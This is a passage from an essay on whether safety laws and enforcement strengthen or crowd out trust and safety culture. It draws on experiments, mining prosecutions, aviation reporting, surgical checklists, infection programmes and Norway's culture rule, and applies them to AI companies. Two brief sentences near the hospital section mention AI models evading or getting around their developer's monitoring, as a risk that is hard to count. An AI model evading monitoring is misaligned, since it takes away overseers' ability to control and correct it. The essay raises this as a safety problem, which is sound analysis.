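The researchers tested the model on 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard, who played nine rounds for real money. The probability of enforcement was 10, 50 or 90 per cent for the first three rounds, depending on the session, and 10 per cent for the last six. In the five of six sessions where players had a new partner every round, the share of contracts that contractors kept rose from 41 per cent in the fourth round to 77 per cent in the ninth. Thirty-three of the 69 contractors went from breaking contracts to keeping them, and none of them went back. Contractors were also more likely to keep a contract if their group had spent more rounds under weak enforcement and fewer under moderate enforcement,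 as the model predicts.

But many clients stopped hiring. In the last round, 35 of the 69 refused, and contractors kept 26 of the 69 possible contracts. In the session that began with 90 per cent enforcement, they had kept 12 of a possible 14 in each of the first three rounds. Although weak enforcement seems to have made contractors more honest, strong enforcement led to more completed work.

In the remaining session, partners stayed together throughout. All eight pairs completed their contract in the eighth round, but in the ninth, when they had no future dealings to protect, no client hired. Cooperation that depends on meeting again, as in Putnam's choirs and credit associations, may end once people learn that someone is about to leave.

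A business choosing an AI supplier is in a position like the client's. Without a safety law, it has to find out which developers are careful. If a law made compensation fairly likely, the business might stop checking, and careful developers would then lose an advantage. This is a good argument against laws that reassure customers without deterring developers from carelessness.

The study by Bohnet and colleagues is a much weaker argument for having little law. It shows that weak enforcement no longer favours honesty if clients can't judge well enough who is honest. Outsiders find it very hard to judge how careful an AI company is. Clients in the model can also refuse the deal or receive full compensation, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no say in it, and no court could fully compensate them.

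### Contracts that support cooperation

Formal and informal commitments between business partners often support each other. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger (2002) surveyed managers who bought information services from other companies and found that those who wrote more detailed contracts also tended to have more cooperative relations with their suppliers, and that having both was associated with better performance. A contract that sets out what happens when a system fails removes some reasons for suspicion, and a good relationship helps the parties deal with what the contract leaves out.

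The managers reported on their own relationships at a single point in time, so the survey can't show whether contracts improve cooperation or whether people who get on well find it easier to agree on details. The parties had also negotiated their contracts, whereas engineers whose company imposes a procedure on them have less reason to see it as a shared commitment.

A more recent experiment, reported in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025), varied both trust and enforcement in markets where employers offered wages and workers chose how hard to work. To vary trust, the researchers showed some employers examples of trustworthy workers from earlier sessions and showed others untrustworthy ones. Under the weakest rules, employers could break their wage promises and could not recognise workers they had met before. Under stronger rules,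 wage promises were binding, and under the strongest, employers could also track each worker's past performance.

Better enforcement produced a large gain among trusting employers but little or no gain among distrustful ones. Trusting employers tried paying high wages, learned which workers responded with high effort, and kept rewarding them. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they never learned who would have responded. Rules and trust were complements here, and enforcement did not displace trust.

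The results of Bartling and colleagues' experiment may differ from those of Kosfeld and Falk's game because the experiment's first improvement bound the employer, while the game's minimum restricted the worker. AI safety laws contain both kinds of rule. A duty to log every anomaly restricts engineers, while a ban on retaliation binds the company and makes its promise to welcome bad news more believable.

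### Prosecutions after a mining disaster

In 1996 four miners drowned at the Gretley colliery in New South Wales when they broke into the flooded workings of an abandoned mine. They had relied on inaccurate maps supplied by the government department that regulated the mine. The inspectorate had traditionally advised mines and persuaded them to improve. Under political pressure after the disaster, it adopted a much tougher prosecution policy and prosecuted individual managers and a surveyor as well as companies.

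Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the role of trust*, followed the mines inspectorate over 20 years. They found that an inappropriate prosecution policy could stop dialogue between mines and inspectors, who dealt with each other constantly. Mines withheld information, and fear of prosecution discouraged companies from investigating accidents themselves and fixing the problems they found.

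Formal rules can weaken trust by giving managers a reason to withhold information. A candid accident report helps a manager prevent the next accident, but it may also be the best evidence against him. Under the state's safety law, prosecutors did not have to prove that a manager had been careless, so even one who believed he had been careful had reason to say little. After an accident, some companies sent in lawyers, who advised employees to cooperate with investigators only as far as the law required. The inspectorate then had less information and had to rely more on its formal powers, which gave companies another reason to involve lawyers.

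The trade journalist Blair Price writes in *ACARP* that another report by the two researchers, based on about 150 interviews at 10 coal mines in New South Wales and Queensland, found that legal fears were creating mistrust.

Gunningham and Sinclair also criticise the earlier approach, because they think inspectors who only advise and persuade can be captured by the industry and come to see its problems as its managers do. Miners then have no reason to believe that reporting a danger to an inspector will change anything. The earlier approach protected the inspectors' relationship with managers but may have harmed their relationship with workers.

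Managers who fear prosecution have an interest in telling researchers that it harms safety, so their accounts need support from other evidence. Australian mining as a whole became safer during these years, which suggests that any harm from prosecution was smaller than the gains from other causes.

### Persuasion first, punishment later

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to avoid both mistakes. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and, if the firm doesn't respond, moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal prosecution and finally loss of licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

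The regulator rarely uses anything but persuasion with a well-meaning firm, so the firm has little reason to feel distrusted. A firm that wants to exploit the regulator's patience knows that tougher enforcement will follow. The regulator's severity depends on how the firm responds, unlike the moderate enforcement in Bohnet and colleagues' model, where every breach carries the same chance of a penalty.

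The European Commission's powers under the AI Act range from requesting information to having a model recalled, which provides several levels of such a pyramid. California's law provides fewer. The state's Attorney General can talk informally to a developer, but the law's only penalty is a fine that would have little effect on the largest developers, so the threat of a penalty adds little to persuasion.

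The pyramid also depends on the regulator seeing the first failures and on everyone surviving them. This is a reasonable assumption for a factory that repeatedly exceeds a pollution limit. A regulator worried about AI catastrophes would have to escalate before any harm occurred, based on signs such as a missing test or an unexplained result. Companies would need a reason to reveal those signs.

### Protected reports in aviation

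American aviation gives pilots such a reason. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns, and it issues alerts when reports point to a hazard.

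A pilot who reports within 10 days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA discovers the violation in some other way. The violation must have been inadvertent, the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years, and the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The FAA can still record that a violation took place. The scheme thus distinguishes punishable violations from excusable ones much as Reason's just culture does, and it follows his advice to separate reporting from punishment.

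NASA has received well over a million reports, so the protection persuades many people to report. Nobody can calculate accident rates from these reports, because pilots choose what to send in, and a pilot who fears a suspension has more reason to report than one whose error nobody could have noticed. It is also hard to say how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

An AI version of the aviation scheme could let engineers describe near misses to a body that had no power to fine their employer. This would fill a gap, since the incident rules in California and the EU require few reports of near misses. But the aviation scheme mainly protects individuals from losing their licences over honest mistakes. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer than the state. Many of the worst AI risks would also come from deliberate decisions, such as launching before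 tests are complete, and a scheme for inadvertent errors should not excuse those decisions.

### Procedures and judgement

Even a rule that offends nobody takes time and attention. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that organisations keep adding procedures after accidents and seldom remove any. He accepts that formal rules have prevented much harm, but he thinks each new layer achieves less than the last. He also thinks staff end up putting paperwork first and lose some of their ability to deal with events that no procedure covers.

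One of Dekker's examples is Swissair Flight 111, whose pilots smelled smoke over the Atlantic in 1998. They worked through the smoke checklist and prepared to dump fuel before landing, as procedure required. The fire spread and the aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Dekker uses the case to show that people blame pilots for being rigid when they follow a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, but also for breaking the rules when they improvise and fail.

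The example is weaker evidence against checklists than it seems, because Canadian investigators concluded that the pilots could not have landed in time even if they had begun descending immediately. It also doesn't show that people do better without a checklist. Most crews who smell smoke have a minor fault and plenty of time, so the procedure is probably right for them.

The concern in AI is that staff will learn to ignore safety rules they find pointless. Some biologists already complain about such rules, such as having to wash their hands for 15 minutes after touching something they know to be harmless. They conclude that the rule exists to protect the institution from blame. An AI company could cause the same reaction if it required as long a risk assessment for a new button as for a new model. Its engineers would soon have a standard set of answers, and might paste them in even when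 the assessment mattered.

Pointless rules are only part of the problem, however. Trained people who work with dangerous viruses also put off replacing filters, a necessary task, because nothing went wrong the last time they waited. Removing bad rules would not fix this complacency, but unannounced inspections might. A company can reduce the problem of pointless rules by keeping its strictest procedures for its most dangerous work, and by letting engineers challenge a rule openly instead of quietly evading it.

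### From day-care centres to AI companies

The parents in Haifa faced a fine of a few dollars, and most of the laboratory games lasted no more than about an hour. Large AI companies face far heavier penalties in the EU, and their lawyers will calculate the risk regardless of how anyone feels about being distrusted. Fines are therefore likely to work more like ordinary deterrents on these companies than they did on the parents.

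Crowding out is more plausible among the staff. Many people who work on AI safety chose the job because they care about it, so they have goodwill to lose. Managers can offend them with a badly designed procedure, much as the principals offended their agents. The mining evidence is more relevant here than the games because it concerns experienced professionals, real dangers and the sharing of information. But it mostly shows the effect of threatening individuals with prosecution, which the main AI safety laws do not do.

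California's random workplace inspections are the best evidence that enforcement doesn't have to backfire. Injuries fell even though the inspections could lead to penalties. But inspectors could see many of the hazards for themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about dangers that only employees know about.

For those dangers, a rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much candour a company can lose and still benefit from a law. Suppose a company's engineers notice 100 odd results a year and mention 60 of them, and the company investigates half of those, or 30. A new law then requires it to investigate every result that anyone mentions. If the procedure annoys the engineers and they mention only 50, the company still investigates 20 more than before. The law would do more harm than good only if they mentioned fewer than 30.

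That would mean losing over half of their reports. Kosfeld and Falk found about as large a drop with their lowest minimum, but later repetitions suggest the drop is usually smaller. However, the calculation treats all reports as equally important. If the engineers kept logging trivial faults and withheld only results that could delay a launch, the company could investigate more reports than before and still miss the most important one.

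## Whether hospital safety reforms depend on culture

The figures in that calculation are invented because nobody can count what engineers keep to themselves. Hospitals, however, count deaths and infections, and thousands of them have introduced the same safety reforms, some by choice and others because they were required to. The complements view predicts that such a reform achieves more where staff wanted it or already worked well together, while the substitutes view predicts that it achieves more where practice had been poor.

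Researchers have paid especially close attention to a checklist for surgical teams and a set of precautions against bloodstream infections in intensive care. Both reforms produced impressive results in the hospitals that first tried them, but their effect was much less clear when governments extended them to more hospitals.

### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and takes about two minutes. The team stops to confirm basic facts, such as who the patient is and which operation is planned. In a 2009 study led by Alex Haynes, eight hospitals in countries as different as Tanzania and Canada compared their results before and after introducing it. MDedge's *Reliance on Checklist Cuts Surgical Deaths*, a news report on the study, says complications among more than 7,600 patients fell from 11 to 7 per cent, and deaths in hospital from 1.5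 to 0.8 per cent.

The fall in complications did not consistently match improvements in the steps that the checklist prompts, so the researchers suspected that the checklist also helped by getting staff to talk to each other. They asked staff before and after hospitals adopted the checklist to rate six statements on a five-point scale, such as whether colleagues encouraged them to report safety concerns. Across the seven hospitals that gave out the survey, the average rating rose from 3.91 to 4.01. Hospitals with larger rises tended to have larger falls in complications, with a correlation of 0.71.

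With only seven hospitals, one unusual hospital could account for much of that correlation. Staff who notice fewer complications may also give more positive answers, so safer surgery could have caused the better climate. The correlation is also between two changes. To find out whether the checklist's benefits depend on existing culture, researchers would have to compare each hospital's score before the checklist with how much its patients then benefited. All eight hospitals had volunteered and had leaders committed to safety, so the study provides little evidence about hospitals that didn't want a checklist.

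### Ontario's near-perfect compliance

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The ministry did not directly order hospitals to use one, but every surgical hospital in the study had introduced a checklist by September of that year. Hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on.

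*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared two three-month periods at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations in total. One period ended three months before each hospital introduced its checklist, and the other began three months after.

| Outcome, adjusted for the mix of patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
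| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days, all patients | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Deaths, patients admitted to hospital | 1.71% | 1.58% |
| Deaths, emergency operations | 4.51% | 4.12% |
| Complications, all patients | 3.86% | 3.82% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Complications among Ontario's children also stayed about the same, at 4.08 per cent before and 4.12 per cent after.

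### Whether Ontario could have missed a benefit

The study was large enough to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but not a smaller one. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. Three earlier before-and-after studies had together found 43 per cent fewer deaths, so Urbach and colleagues are right that they had enough patients to detect a similar effect. But if the checklist really reduced the odds of death by 9 per cent, their best estimate, a rough calculation from the interval suggests that a study this precise would find a statistically significant effect only about three times in 10.

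Some of the checklist's supporters replied in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* Two of the four, Bryce Taylor and Richard Reznick, had led the Toronto part of the eight-hospital study, and the other two worked for the Scottish government. They took the study's p-value of 0.07 to mean that they could say with 93 per cent confidence that 70 people had died because there was no checklist. This is a common mistake, because a p-value is not the probability that the checklist failed to work. It means that a difference at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time if the checklist had no effect. They are right, however, that a fall of 0.06 percentage points would matter if it were real, since it would amount to about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

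They also argued that the study measured results too early, because a team needs long preparation and practice to use a checklist well. Urbach and colleagues had found similar results over shorter and longer periods, but their main comparison ends six months after each hospital introduced the checklist. If the checklist works by gradually changing how people talk to each other, six months may be too short to see the effect.

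Another objection was that most of the operations were minor, so a benefit for the sickest patients could disappear in the average. This would be a good explanation if deaths after emergency operations had fallen steeply, but they fell by about 9 per cent, much the same as for everyone else, and that fall could also be due to chance.

The most important objection concerns the compliance figures, which nobody audited. Taylor, who had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's hospital, recalled that colleagues and nurses repeatedly had to remind some surgeons to take the checklist seriously. In an editorial accompanying the study, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, mainly doubted the self-reported 100% compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

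Evidence from a Dutch hospital seems to support these doubts, but Urbach and colleagues think much of the pattern probably reflects which patients had their checklists completed. The hospital had made the checklist compulsory, yet staff completed it fully in only 39 per cent of operations. The odds of death were 77 per cent lower than before for patients with a complete checklist, and no lower for those with a partly completed one. However, a team is more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding heavily and there is no time, and such patients die more often whatever the team does.

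### Two readings of Ontario

People who think rules need a supportive culture often cite Ontario as a case of paper compliance, arguing that hospitals required to publish a percentage made sure it was high but never had the conversations that prevent errors. Another possible explanation is that the checklist prevents few deaths anywhere, in which case Ontario's results are not evidence about culture. The first study may have overstated the checklist's effect, because the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, there was no control group, and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an improvement.

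Urbach and colleagues tried to separate these readings by comparing hospitals that adopted the checklist early with those that began around April 2010, the most common starting month, or later. They assumed the early adopters were keener on the checklist, but found that those hospitals didn't benefit more. This counts slightly against complements, although a hospital may start early for many other reasons, such as having a smaller surgical department to train. There was also little sign of a distinct group of hospitals where the checklist worked well. Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three, and chance alone would produce about five significant changes among 101 hospitals.

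The benefit of a checklist might depend on training. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training, and several studies that combined a checklist with such training found large benefits. However, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which surgical teams received training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate in that study was 0.9 per cent beforehand and 1.0 per cent afterwards, although infections after bowel surgery fell by half.

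According to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, the National Patient Safety Agency also required every hospital in England and Wales to use the checklist by February 2010. A British study of 965 orthopaedic patients found that the death rate fell from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent, a difference of only one or two deaths.

More recent research has not settled the matter. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reviews 13 studies published up to 2021, all of which compare either patients before and after a checklist was introduced or non-randomised groups.

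### Hospitals that volunteer

Scotland introduced the checklist from 2008 with a local champion at every hospital and continuous monitoring. The Longwoods article says the surgical death rate had been flat for three years, then fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points a year for the next three. The article attributes this to the way Scotland won over its clinicians. But surgical results tend to improve over time, and there was no comparison group. Ontario's supposedly failed reform also coincided with a fall of 0.06 points, over about nine months, so the two places may have differed less than the argument about them suggests.

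South Carolina tried to persuade hospitals to use surgical safety checklists rather than order them to. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change* describes the state's 12-part programme, which was voluntary and open to every hospital there that performed surgery. Each hospital that joined had to form a leadership team of both clinicians and executives. The designers thought a checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave, and they blamed the uneven results of earlier large-scale efforts on the lack of such change.

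Researchers studying a voluntary programme can compare hospitals that took part with hospitals that didn't, which was not possible in Ontario. But these hospitals differ in more than the checklist. Suppose each of a state's 50 hospitals has 100 surgical deaths a year, and the checklist saves nobody. Fifteen of the hospitals have just appointed energetic chiefs of surgery, who hire more nurses and reduce deaths to 90 each. These chiefs also sign up for the checklist programme. A researcher would then find that deaths fell by 10 per cent at the participating hospitals and not at all elsewhere.

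Comparing each hospital with its own past doesn't separate the checklist's effect from the new chief's, because the two arrived at about the same time. Even if both groups of hospitals had followed the same trend for years beforehand, the new chiefs could still explain why the groups diverged. Researchers introduce a second selection bias if they count only the hospitals that finish the programme, because badly run hospitals are more likely to drop out.

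If energetic leadership counts as a strong culture, the comparison still doesn't show what the complements view claims, because in this example the checklist adds nothing, even at the well-led hospitals. The same problem would arise if AI companies that had signed a voluntary code had fewer incidents than those that hadn't.

### Michigan's infections

A central line is a tube that doctors put into a large vein to give drugs or monitor a very sick patient. Bacteria can travel along the tube into the blood and cause infections that are often serious and sometimes fatal. In the Keystone project, more than 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, tried to prevent these infections with five precautions: washing hands, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, covering the patient with full sterile drapes, choosing the safest vein and removing lines as soon as possible.

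*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported that the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The average fell from 7.7 to 1.4 about a year and a half later, according to *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a US government summary.

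Popular accounts credited the project's success to a checklist of the five precautions, but the project also had a programme to change how staff worked together and regular meetings where units compared their infection rates. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) summarises a theory that units wanted to keep up with their peers and came to see infections as a problem they could solve together instead of an unavoidable risk of intensive care. Organisers mostly used persuasion, with an occasional threat for units that lagged behind. This resembles Putnam's account of civic life, in which people cooperate because others will notice if they don't. However, researchers developed the theory afterwards, and nobody had observed the units during the project.

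The Michigan study had no control group. But in a later trial that randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to the programme, infections fell faster than the general downward trend, so the programme probably does prevent them.

### England tries to match Michigan

England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version, called Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. About 96 per cent of the country's adult intensive care units took part, which largely avoided the problem of relying on volunteers. Units joined in four groups, mostly by region, at different times, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison.

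| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Meetings | Workshops every six months for all units | Two training events for each group of units |
| The precautions | New to the units as a package | Official policy since 2007 |
| Average infections per 1,000 catheter days at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| At the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |

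It is unclear whether the programme in England contributed to the wider fall in infections across the country's hospitals. Infections in adult units fell by 60 per cent, as the last two rows show, but they were falling just as fast in units that had not yet joined. Each new group started at roughly the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had caught before arriving in intensive care, which the programme did not target, declined in parallel.

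The comparison may understate the effect. The waiting units could read about the precautions on a public website, and some may have worked harder because they knew their turn was coming. Units that attended both training days sent in more complete data than the others but did not have lower infection rates.

### Why units responded differently

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing staff in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 people. Staff in one unit thought the programme had transformed their care. Staff in five said it had strengthened improvements already under way. Staff in the other 11 programme units gave it little credit for anything except a new data collection system. One of the researchers had been the programme's senior clinical adviser, which makes these unflattering findings somewhat more credible.

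Many staff saw the programme as another order from the government. They were used to targets they found harsh, and some suspected that managers would use the infection data to shame them. Others felt insulted because they thought they had already solved the problem. Someone crossed out the programme's title on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". A few doctors objected that there was no good evidence for wearing hats and masks, and this small dispute damaged the rest of the programme.

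Resentment was only part of the explanation. Some of the 11 units already had very few infections, so the programme could prevent few more. Others found that their rate was high but dismissed the data as bad. Hierarchy could also lead staff to skip a precaution that everyone knew about. One junior doctor had put in central lines with gloves as the only protective equipment because a senior doctor did it that way, and disobeying him would have made "the rest of your day miserable".

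The transformed unit also had a high infection rate, and earlier attempts to reduce it had failed. Its staff hadn't known how high the rate was until they measured it. A young consultant (a senior doctor in the NHS) persuaded his colleagues to follow the same rules as the juniors. A senior nurse watched each time a doctor put in a line and was allowed to interrupt, even if the doctor was a consultant. The unit's reported infections fell to zero.

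In the units that improved, leaders also used the programme's government backing to ask for money and equipment, and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. The programme's official origin annoyed one consultant but gave another the authority to change things. An engineer who has argued for months for better monitoring of a model might use a new AI law in the same way.

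The fieldwork can't show that leadership caused the differences. Units with persuasive leaders may also have had more nurses or better equipment, and the researchers did not measure such things. They also sorted units by how much credit staff gave the programme, so a unit where the programme had "low impact" could still have been among the safest in the country.

England's experience also counts against the view that resented rules must fail. For years before the programme, English hospitals had faced inspections and compulsory reporting of certain infections. In 2009, the year it began, part of some hospitals' income also came to depend on demonstrating compliance. Staff described much of this as coercive. Yet English units began with less than half of Michigan's infection rate and went on improving. Many other things changed in those years, so the policies may have contributed little to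 the improvement, but they evidently did not prevent it.

### Complements or substitutes

None of these studies measured culture before a reform and then compared how much each hospital gained from it, so none directly tests whether rules and culture are complements. The English fieldwork suggests why the answer is hard to find. "Weak culture" can mean careless practice, which leaves more harm for a rule to prevent, or senior people who won't listen, which makes the rule less likely to work. A rule may achieve little in a unit that is already careful or in one whose consultants reject it, and most in a unit with bad results and a respected leader who wants to improve them.

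That last combination describes only one of the 17 units, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. In the worked example, it would mean replacing C with two numbers, one for how careful people already are and one for how willing they are to change. The rule would achieve more where people were more willing to change, and less where they were already more careful. A survey that combined the two into a single score could easily show no relationship between that score and the rule's effect.

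Doctors at the hospitals already knew which precautions prevent infections, but the hospitals had trouble getting people to take them every time. Nobody has a similar list of precautions for preventing an AI system from evading its developer's control, so a company's procedures could be wrong even if its staff followed them perfectly.

Infections are also common enough to count. The transformed unit changed because its own figures shocked the staff, and they could watch the figures improve month by month. Rare events can't be tracked this way. In a group of Canadian hospitals described in the Longwoods paper, there were four operations on the wrong side of the body in the year before the checklist and none in the year after. When a surgeon told Taylor about this result, Taylor advised waiting before publishing, since one good year might not last.

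Waiting doesn't help much with catastrophes. Suppose five AI companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, and a new rule halves that chance. Over 10 years, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is about 61 per cent without the rule and 78 per cent with it. Since there will probably be no catastrophe in either case, a useless rule would probably look as if it had worked.

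Companies could instead count warning signs, such as how often a model gets around its monitoring, but these counts depend on how hard people look. Even infection counts have this problem. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes substantial variation in how units in Matching Michigan detected and reported infections. Among 17 units that allowed their records to be checked, the one that tested most took about eight times as many blood samples per patient day as the one that tested least. A unit that tests less will find fewer infections, and similarly, an AI company that seldom checks how its models behave may record the fewest warning signs in the industry.

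## Whether a regulator can measure and require a safety culture

If a company finds more warning signs when its people look harder, a regulator may be tempted to require the habit of looking. Norway has required oil companies to promote a sound safety culture since 2002. In 2011 the US nuclear regulator told power plants what culture it expected of them, and the EU's Code now asks AI companies for a "healthy risk culture". Such explicit requirements are still rare, according to *HSE culture in the petroleum industry*, a study of how two Norwegian oil companies interpreted their country's requirement.

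### The case for requiring it

Norway's petroleum regulations mostly set broad goals and leave each company to devise its own safety system. In 2001 the regulator added a duty to promote a "sound health, safety and environment culture". It left the term undefined so that companies would work out what it meant for them. The regulator, now called Havtil, still imposes this duty in section 15 of its Framework Regulations.

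Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, interviewed six of the regulator's staff and traced how its documents used the word "culture". The officials had wanted companies to examine how they were run, rather than correct one breach at a time. They also needed a legal basis, because they believed the regulations had to authorise every subject they raised with a company.

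The safety culture requirement let officials question people whom inspectors seldom reach. *Regulating the Intangible* (Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov, 2017) reports an example from one official. The regulator asked top managers what information on their desks showed them how safety was really going. They could only point to monthly accident statistics, which reveal little about the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

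The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a policy statement in 2011 that describes nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. The statement is not a regulation, so the NRC can't fine a plant whose staff lack a questioning attitude. But it can fine a plant for punishing a worker who raises a safety concern, because a separate regulation forbids this and the NRC can prove that it happened.

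The IAEA also advises regulators not to write detailed rules about culture. As Antonsen and colleagues summarise its advice, a regulator should set a general requirement for management systems and use it to discuss culture with the operator, who remains responsible for safety.

### T-shirts and a circular argument

Norwegian oil companies did not respond as the regulator had hoped. One official called the requirement "food for the consultants", who sold the companies culture surveys and programmes aimed at the attitudes of front-line workers. Some had individuals sign safety contracts, and there were T-shirts with the words "I am responsible for safety here".

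The original wording contributed to the problem because it described a sound culture as one that leads "everyone" to take responsibility. The regulator removed that word in 2011. Its guidance now states that culture is not an individual quality, that managers' behaviour matters at every level, and that companies should look critically at conflicts between their goals.

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey objected to this use of the idea. She argued that talk of safety culture tends to become talk about the attitudes of individual workers, often those with the least authority, and so hides differences in power and conflicts of interest within the company. A deckhand can wear a safety T-shirt, but he doesn't decide how many people work on the deck or how quickly they must unload a ship. Similarly, an AI company can tell its engineers that safety is everyone's job without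 letting any of them change a launch date.

Gudela Grote and Johannes Weichbrodt (2013) object on more practical grounds. They want regulators to "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead", because trying to understand and apply the concept distracts people from more obvious safety problems. They think regulators should concentrate on the parts of a safety management system that they can see and change.

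Reporting lines are one part of a safety culture that a regulator could measure. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) quotes the sociologist Andrew Hopkins on BP before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when the company's safety experts had very little power and answered to commercial managers who tended to put production first. After the spill, BP gave the safety experts a strong voice in the boardroom. An inspector could check most of this from an organisation chart and the board's minutes, without judging BP's values.

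The Norwegian regulator's own accident reports show how officials can reason in a circle when they judge a company's safety culture. In November 2002, two containers crushed a worker to death during a lifting operation on an offshore installation. The investigators took the facts that people often broke procedures together and reported incidents inadequately as evidence of a poor culture. They then listed culture among the causes of the broken procedures, and ruled that the company had violated the culture requirement.

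Bye and colleagues point out that it is close to circular to infer a poor culture from violations and then use that culture to explain them. The inference is also invalid, because even if a poor culture always led people to break procedures, they might break them for other reasons. The investigators' own list of causes included inadequate training and deficient procedures.

When the regulator first used the concept of safety culture in investigations, newspapers covered it and one company's shares fell. Companies and unions complained that the regulator had exaggerated, and one official said the unions thought the report insulted their members. The regulator then became very reluctant to use the concept in investigations. But it had already equated a poor safety culture with failure to follow procedures, which Bye and colleagues think may have encouraged companies to concentrate on making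 workers comply.

### What the Norwegian requirement achieved

Antonsen and colleagues are more favourable. They interviewed eight people at the regulator and 13 at three oil companies, and concluded that the requirement had been useful partly because it was vague. Engineers at the regulator had feared that culture would be impossible to supervise, but many came to use the idea to think about how management decisions and working conditions contribute to accidents. One engineer, who had taken a long time to see the point of the requirement, could now defend it "from here to eternity" but hoped that nobody would ever use it as the legal basis for a decision.

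At the companies, arguments about what the requirement meant led people to look for new ways to improve safety. Antonsen and colleagues add that vague rules were not new, since the same regulations require all activities to be "prudent".

Antonsen and colleagues interviewed nobody who worked on the front line, so we can't tell from their study whether a crane operator noticed any difference. The study also relied on people's memories of a policy that some of them had helped create, and it did not compare accident rates. Some company staff said they would have run their culture programmes even without the requirement. Antonsen and colleagues accept that the confusion may have diverted attention from design and technical safety, which Grote and Weichbrodt feared. The requirement changed what people discussed, but nobody knows whether it made the platforms safer.

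Jean-Christophe Le Coze and Siri Wiig (2013) take a position between the two sides. They found that inspectors disagreed about what the requirement meant and struggled to use it in audits, while companies built large programmes that the regulator had never intended. They accept that some people would call this a failure, but argue that an ambiguous concept can push companies to explore problems they would otherwise ignore.

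This seems the most reasonable reading of the Norwegian evidence, provided the regulator doesn't punish companies for giving the wrong answer. This is easier in Norway than in most places, because the regulator, companies and unions there meet regularly and largely trust each other, so a manager can admit to not knowing what a sound culture is. A requirement to have a good culture may therefore work best where trust already exists. An AI regulator that copied section 15 without those relationships would probably get its answers from the company's lawyers.

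### Four ways to measure a culture

A regulator needs to measure culture precisely if it wants to compare companies or find out whether a company is improving, but not if it only wants to start a conversation.

*Culture sécurité, du débat scientifique a l'expérience de régulation norvégienne* (Le Coze and Perinet, 2010) describes a common model of culture with three layers. The first is what an outsider can see, which is how people behave and what they put up on the walls. The second is their norms and values, which an outsider has to talk to them to learn. The deepest consists of assumptions that people seldom state, for instance about whether rules deserve respect. Critics of this model doubt that an organisation has a single culture, since its departments and professions may each have their own.

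Surveys are the cheapest method. Norway's regulator sends a questionnaire to petroleum workers every other year, according to Navingo Career's *Safety Culture Discussion on International Regulators' Forum*. A regulator that runs its own survey can ask every company the same questions, so no company can choose questions that flatter it. But a company-wide average can hide a problem in one group. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 test models for dangerous behaviour. If 90 per cent of the other staff feel comfortable raising concerns but only 40 per cent of the testers do, the overall figure is still 85 per cent. The survey also misses anyone who has already resigned in frustration.

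**Interviews** can reveal why people behave as they do. The Australian miners who admitted filling in their safety cards at home were speaking in private to academics who could not punish them. They might have told a government inspector that they filled in a card at the start of every shift. A company can also suggest whom an inspector should interview and help those people prepare. An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing interviewees at random and including people who recently left.

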